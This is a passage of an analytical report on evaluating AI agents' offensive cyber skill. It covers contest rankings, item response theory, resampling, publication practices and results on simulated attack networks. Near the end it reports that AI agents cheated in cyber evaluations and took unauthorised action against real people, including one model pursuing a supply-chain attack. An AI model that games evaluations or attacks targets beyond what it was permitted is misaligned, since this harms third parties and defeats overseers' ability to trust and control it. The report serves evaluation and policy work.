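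Suppose that two AI teams, X and Y, each come 20th of 200 in different contests with 20 challenges. X solves 16 in a student contest, and Y solves 10 in an expert contest. A human team, L, played in both and solved 16 challenges in the first and 4 in the second. To keep the arithmetic short, treat all the challenges in a contest as equally hard, set *a* to 1 and put the zero of the scale at L's skill. The formula then rearranges to θ − b = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of challenges solved:

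| | Student contest | Expert contest |
|---|---|---|
| L's solve rate | 80% | 20% |
| Difficulty, b | −1.39 | +1.39 |
| AI team's solve rate | X, 80% | Y, 50% |
| AI team's percentile | top 10% | top 10% |
| AI team's skill, θ | 0 | 1.39 |

The two teams have the same percentile, but Y's odds of solving a given challenge are four times X's. Under the model, Y would solve about 19 challenges in the student contest and X about 4 in the expert one.

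This comparison is possible only because of the shared team, L. Without a shared team, the estimates for all the expert challenges and everyone who attempted them could shift up or down the scale together, and the model would fit the results equally well. Shared challenges also link two contests, and an evaluator can create a link afterwards by running one AI system on the challenges from both.

Comparing X and Y through only one shared team is imprecise, though. With 20 challenges per contest, the 95% margin on the gap of 1.39 between X and Y is about 2.1, so X could be the better team. If 50 teams like L had played in both contests, the margin would fall to about 1.4. Most of the remaining error would come from having only 20 results for each AI team.

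CAI and two of Palisade's own agents entered both of Palisade's March 2025 contests. They would be a poor basis for comparing the contests' difficulty, because a harness that couldn't reach servers would make the Cyber Apocalypse challenges look harder than they were. Human teams that entered both contests would be a better basis.

### Where the model fits contests badly

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares AI models using a simpler version of IRT, without the parameter *a*. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each plus or minus 28. On the scale CAISI now uses, 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. Contest tables are missing many results, unlike CAISI's table, which is nearly complete.

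*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in four fields, including cybersecurity, in which item response theory recovered the true order of difficulty despite missing results. Contest data are harder to interpret because a blank cell may mean that a team failed the challenge, never looked at it or had stopped competing. Counting every blank as a failure would treat the 42 Cyber Apocalypse challenges that CAI left unsolved as evidence against it, even though its developers stopped it on the first day. With logs of when each team first opened each challenge, evaluators could exclude the challenges that a team never tried.

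Perfect and zero scores cause a different problem, because the best-fitting skill estimate is infinite for a team that solved everything and minus infinity for a team that solved nothing, like Claude at PlaidCTF. Analysts can avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme skills are rare, but then the assumption partly determines the estimate. IRT can't measure differences in skill that the challenges were too easy or too hard to reveal.

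People and AI agents find different challenges hard, so a single set of difficulty ratings may suit neither. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* addresses a similar problem in general benchmarks by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. With only 20 challenges, each team would have about five results per ability, so it would be more practical to fit the model to the human teams first and then check which challenges the AI solves unexpectedly often.

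### How uncertain a rank is on a 20-challenge board

A contest's organisers could have written 20 different challenges, which might have changed the rankings. Evaluators can estimate how much the rankings depend on the choice of challenges by resampling. They draw 20 challenges at random from the contest, allowing repeats, rank the teams on the new set, and repeat this many times. AISI resamples its own tasks and runs, drawing 1,000 new sets to put a range around each time horizon.

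In AI vs. Humans, CAI missed one challenge of 20. A random draw of 20 challenges from that set, with repeats allowed, leaves out the missed challenge with probability (19 ÷ 20)²⁰, or 36%. In those draws, CAI has full marks and might come around sixth, in the top 1.5%. In the other 64%, it comes 20th at best, behind the 19 teams with full marks. CAI's "top 5%" is therefore near the best it could do in draws that include the missed challenge, but well below its likely rank in draws that leave it out.

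Resampling can also lower a rank sharply. In an invented contest with 400 teams and 20 challenges, ten teams solve everything, an AI team comes 11th with 15 solves, and 40 human teams follow with 14 solves each. All 51 teams solve the same ten easy challenges. The AI team also solves five that the 40 teams miss, and each of the 40 solves the same four that the AI team misses.

In about 31% of draws, the four challenges that favour the human teams come up more often than the five that favour the AI. All 40 human teams then pass the AI, which falls from 11th place (top 2.8%) to 51st (top 12.8%). Real teams would differ more, so fewer would pass it at once. But when people share strengths that agents lack, a small change in the set of challenges can move many human teams above or below an AI team together.

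Resampling covers only the choice of challenges, not how the AI would have done on a second run.

### What to publish beside a percentile

An evaluator who reports a percentile should also publish:

- The numbers of registered, active and scoring teams, because the choice of count can more than double the percentile.
- The scoring rule and a table of which team solved which challenge, with the times of first access and of each flag. Others can then fit a skill model, resample the board or look for known teams. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for similar releases from benchmarks, partly so that others can check whether each item measures what it should. Petrov and Volkov have published their data from AI vs. Humans.
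- The final rank, and the hour of any peak rank. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) lists CAI's "#22 peak" at Cyber Apocalypse beside final ranks from other contests, although CAI finished that one in 859th place.
- The times when the agents started, paused and stopped, because a scoreboard can't distinguish a stalled agent from one that its operators switched off.
- The exact model version and harness. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), part of the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 came down to there being two versions of it. The early one was close to GPT-5.5, and the one given to customers in April was much stronger.
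- The number of agents, the attempts per challenge and the tokens spent, since a larger budget raised AISI's horizon sevenfold.
- Everything that people told the agents after the start, since a few short prompts can turn a failed challenge into a solve.
- All the entries and contests that the developer tried, including failures, because the best of several results flatters an ordinary system.
- The rules on AI for the other teams, so that readers know whether the rivals were people, agents or both.
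- The agents' logs. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it.
- A range for the rank from resampling, and repeated runs on the same challenges after the contest, to separate skill from luck.

The evaluator can collect most of this with little effort, because the contest software and the harness already store it. Repeated runs take the most effort, and organisers may not want to publish access logs that identify players.

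### Contest skill and real attacks

Petrov and Volkov argue that contests are useful because policymakers can interpret a comparison with human teams more easily than a benchmark score. The time horizon serves the same purpose by expressing ability in hours of human work.

Comparing people with and without agents may be even more useful, because it bears directly on how many people could attempt an attack, which a percentile doesn't. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which both novices and technical users struggled with hard contest challenges, even with eight hours and a chatbot based on a model from August 2025. With 2026 agents, users without security expertise can solve all of those challenges. RAND also warns that such tests don't measure what defenders gain from AI.

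Penetration testers object that contest tasks suit AI unusually well. Include Security says that its own work differs in several ways. Its testers search a vast system for whatever is broken, while a contest challenge has one known goal and an intended route to it. A contest player knows at once when a flag is correct, but an apparent flaw in a client's system may turn out to be intended behaviour. Client systems can have millions of lines of code, far more than contest programs, which sometimes have a few hundred. Recklessness can also damage a client's business, whereas in a contest it risks disqualification.

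Some of these differences matter less to a criminal than to a tester. A tester has to find as many flaws as possible and explain them in a report, but an intruder may need only one way in and will usually know when it has worked. Include Security also notes that people often get AI to find real flaws by making the problem more like a contest challenge, with a narrow target and examples of past flaws, and attackers can do the same. The size of real systems is a more serious obstacle, and so is recklessness, since a noisy intruder may alert the defenders.

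Lin et al. compared human professionals with AI agents on a real network, where there was no flag to find. The professionals found between 3 and 13 valid flaws each and kept submitting them throughout their allotted time. Together they found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people had spotted. Most of the agents declared themselves finished early, one of them in under 20 minutes. ARTEMIS was the main exception, so the early stopping was at least partly due to the other harnesses.

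### Results from simulated networks

Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, resemble an attack more closely than a contest board does. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 linked steps. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them, up from 14 in an earlier AISI paper.

In that paper, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run by any of the seven models reached 22 steps. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

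In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for release as a free download, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Models' results on contest-style tasks only partly predict their results on cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 on separate tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on ranges. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

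CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that two models with similar scores on contest-style challenges can differ widely on another hacking task. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of 285 hard challenges from a contest-style training site and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

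The ranges are still easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. AISI gives the model its initial access and deliberately builds a route through the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing a range therefore shows that a model can carry out a long attack, but not how often it would succeed against active defenders.

Contest ranks and range scores do not measure whether an agent stays within its permitted targets. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models involved, Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised software supply-chain attack.
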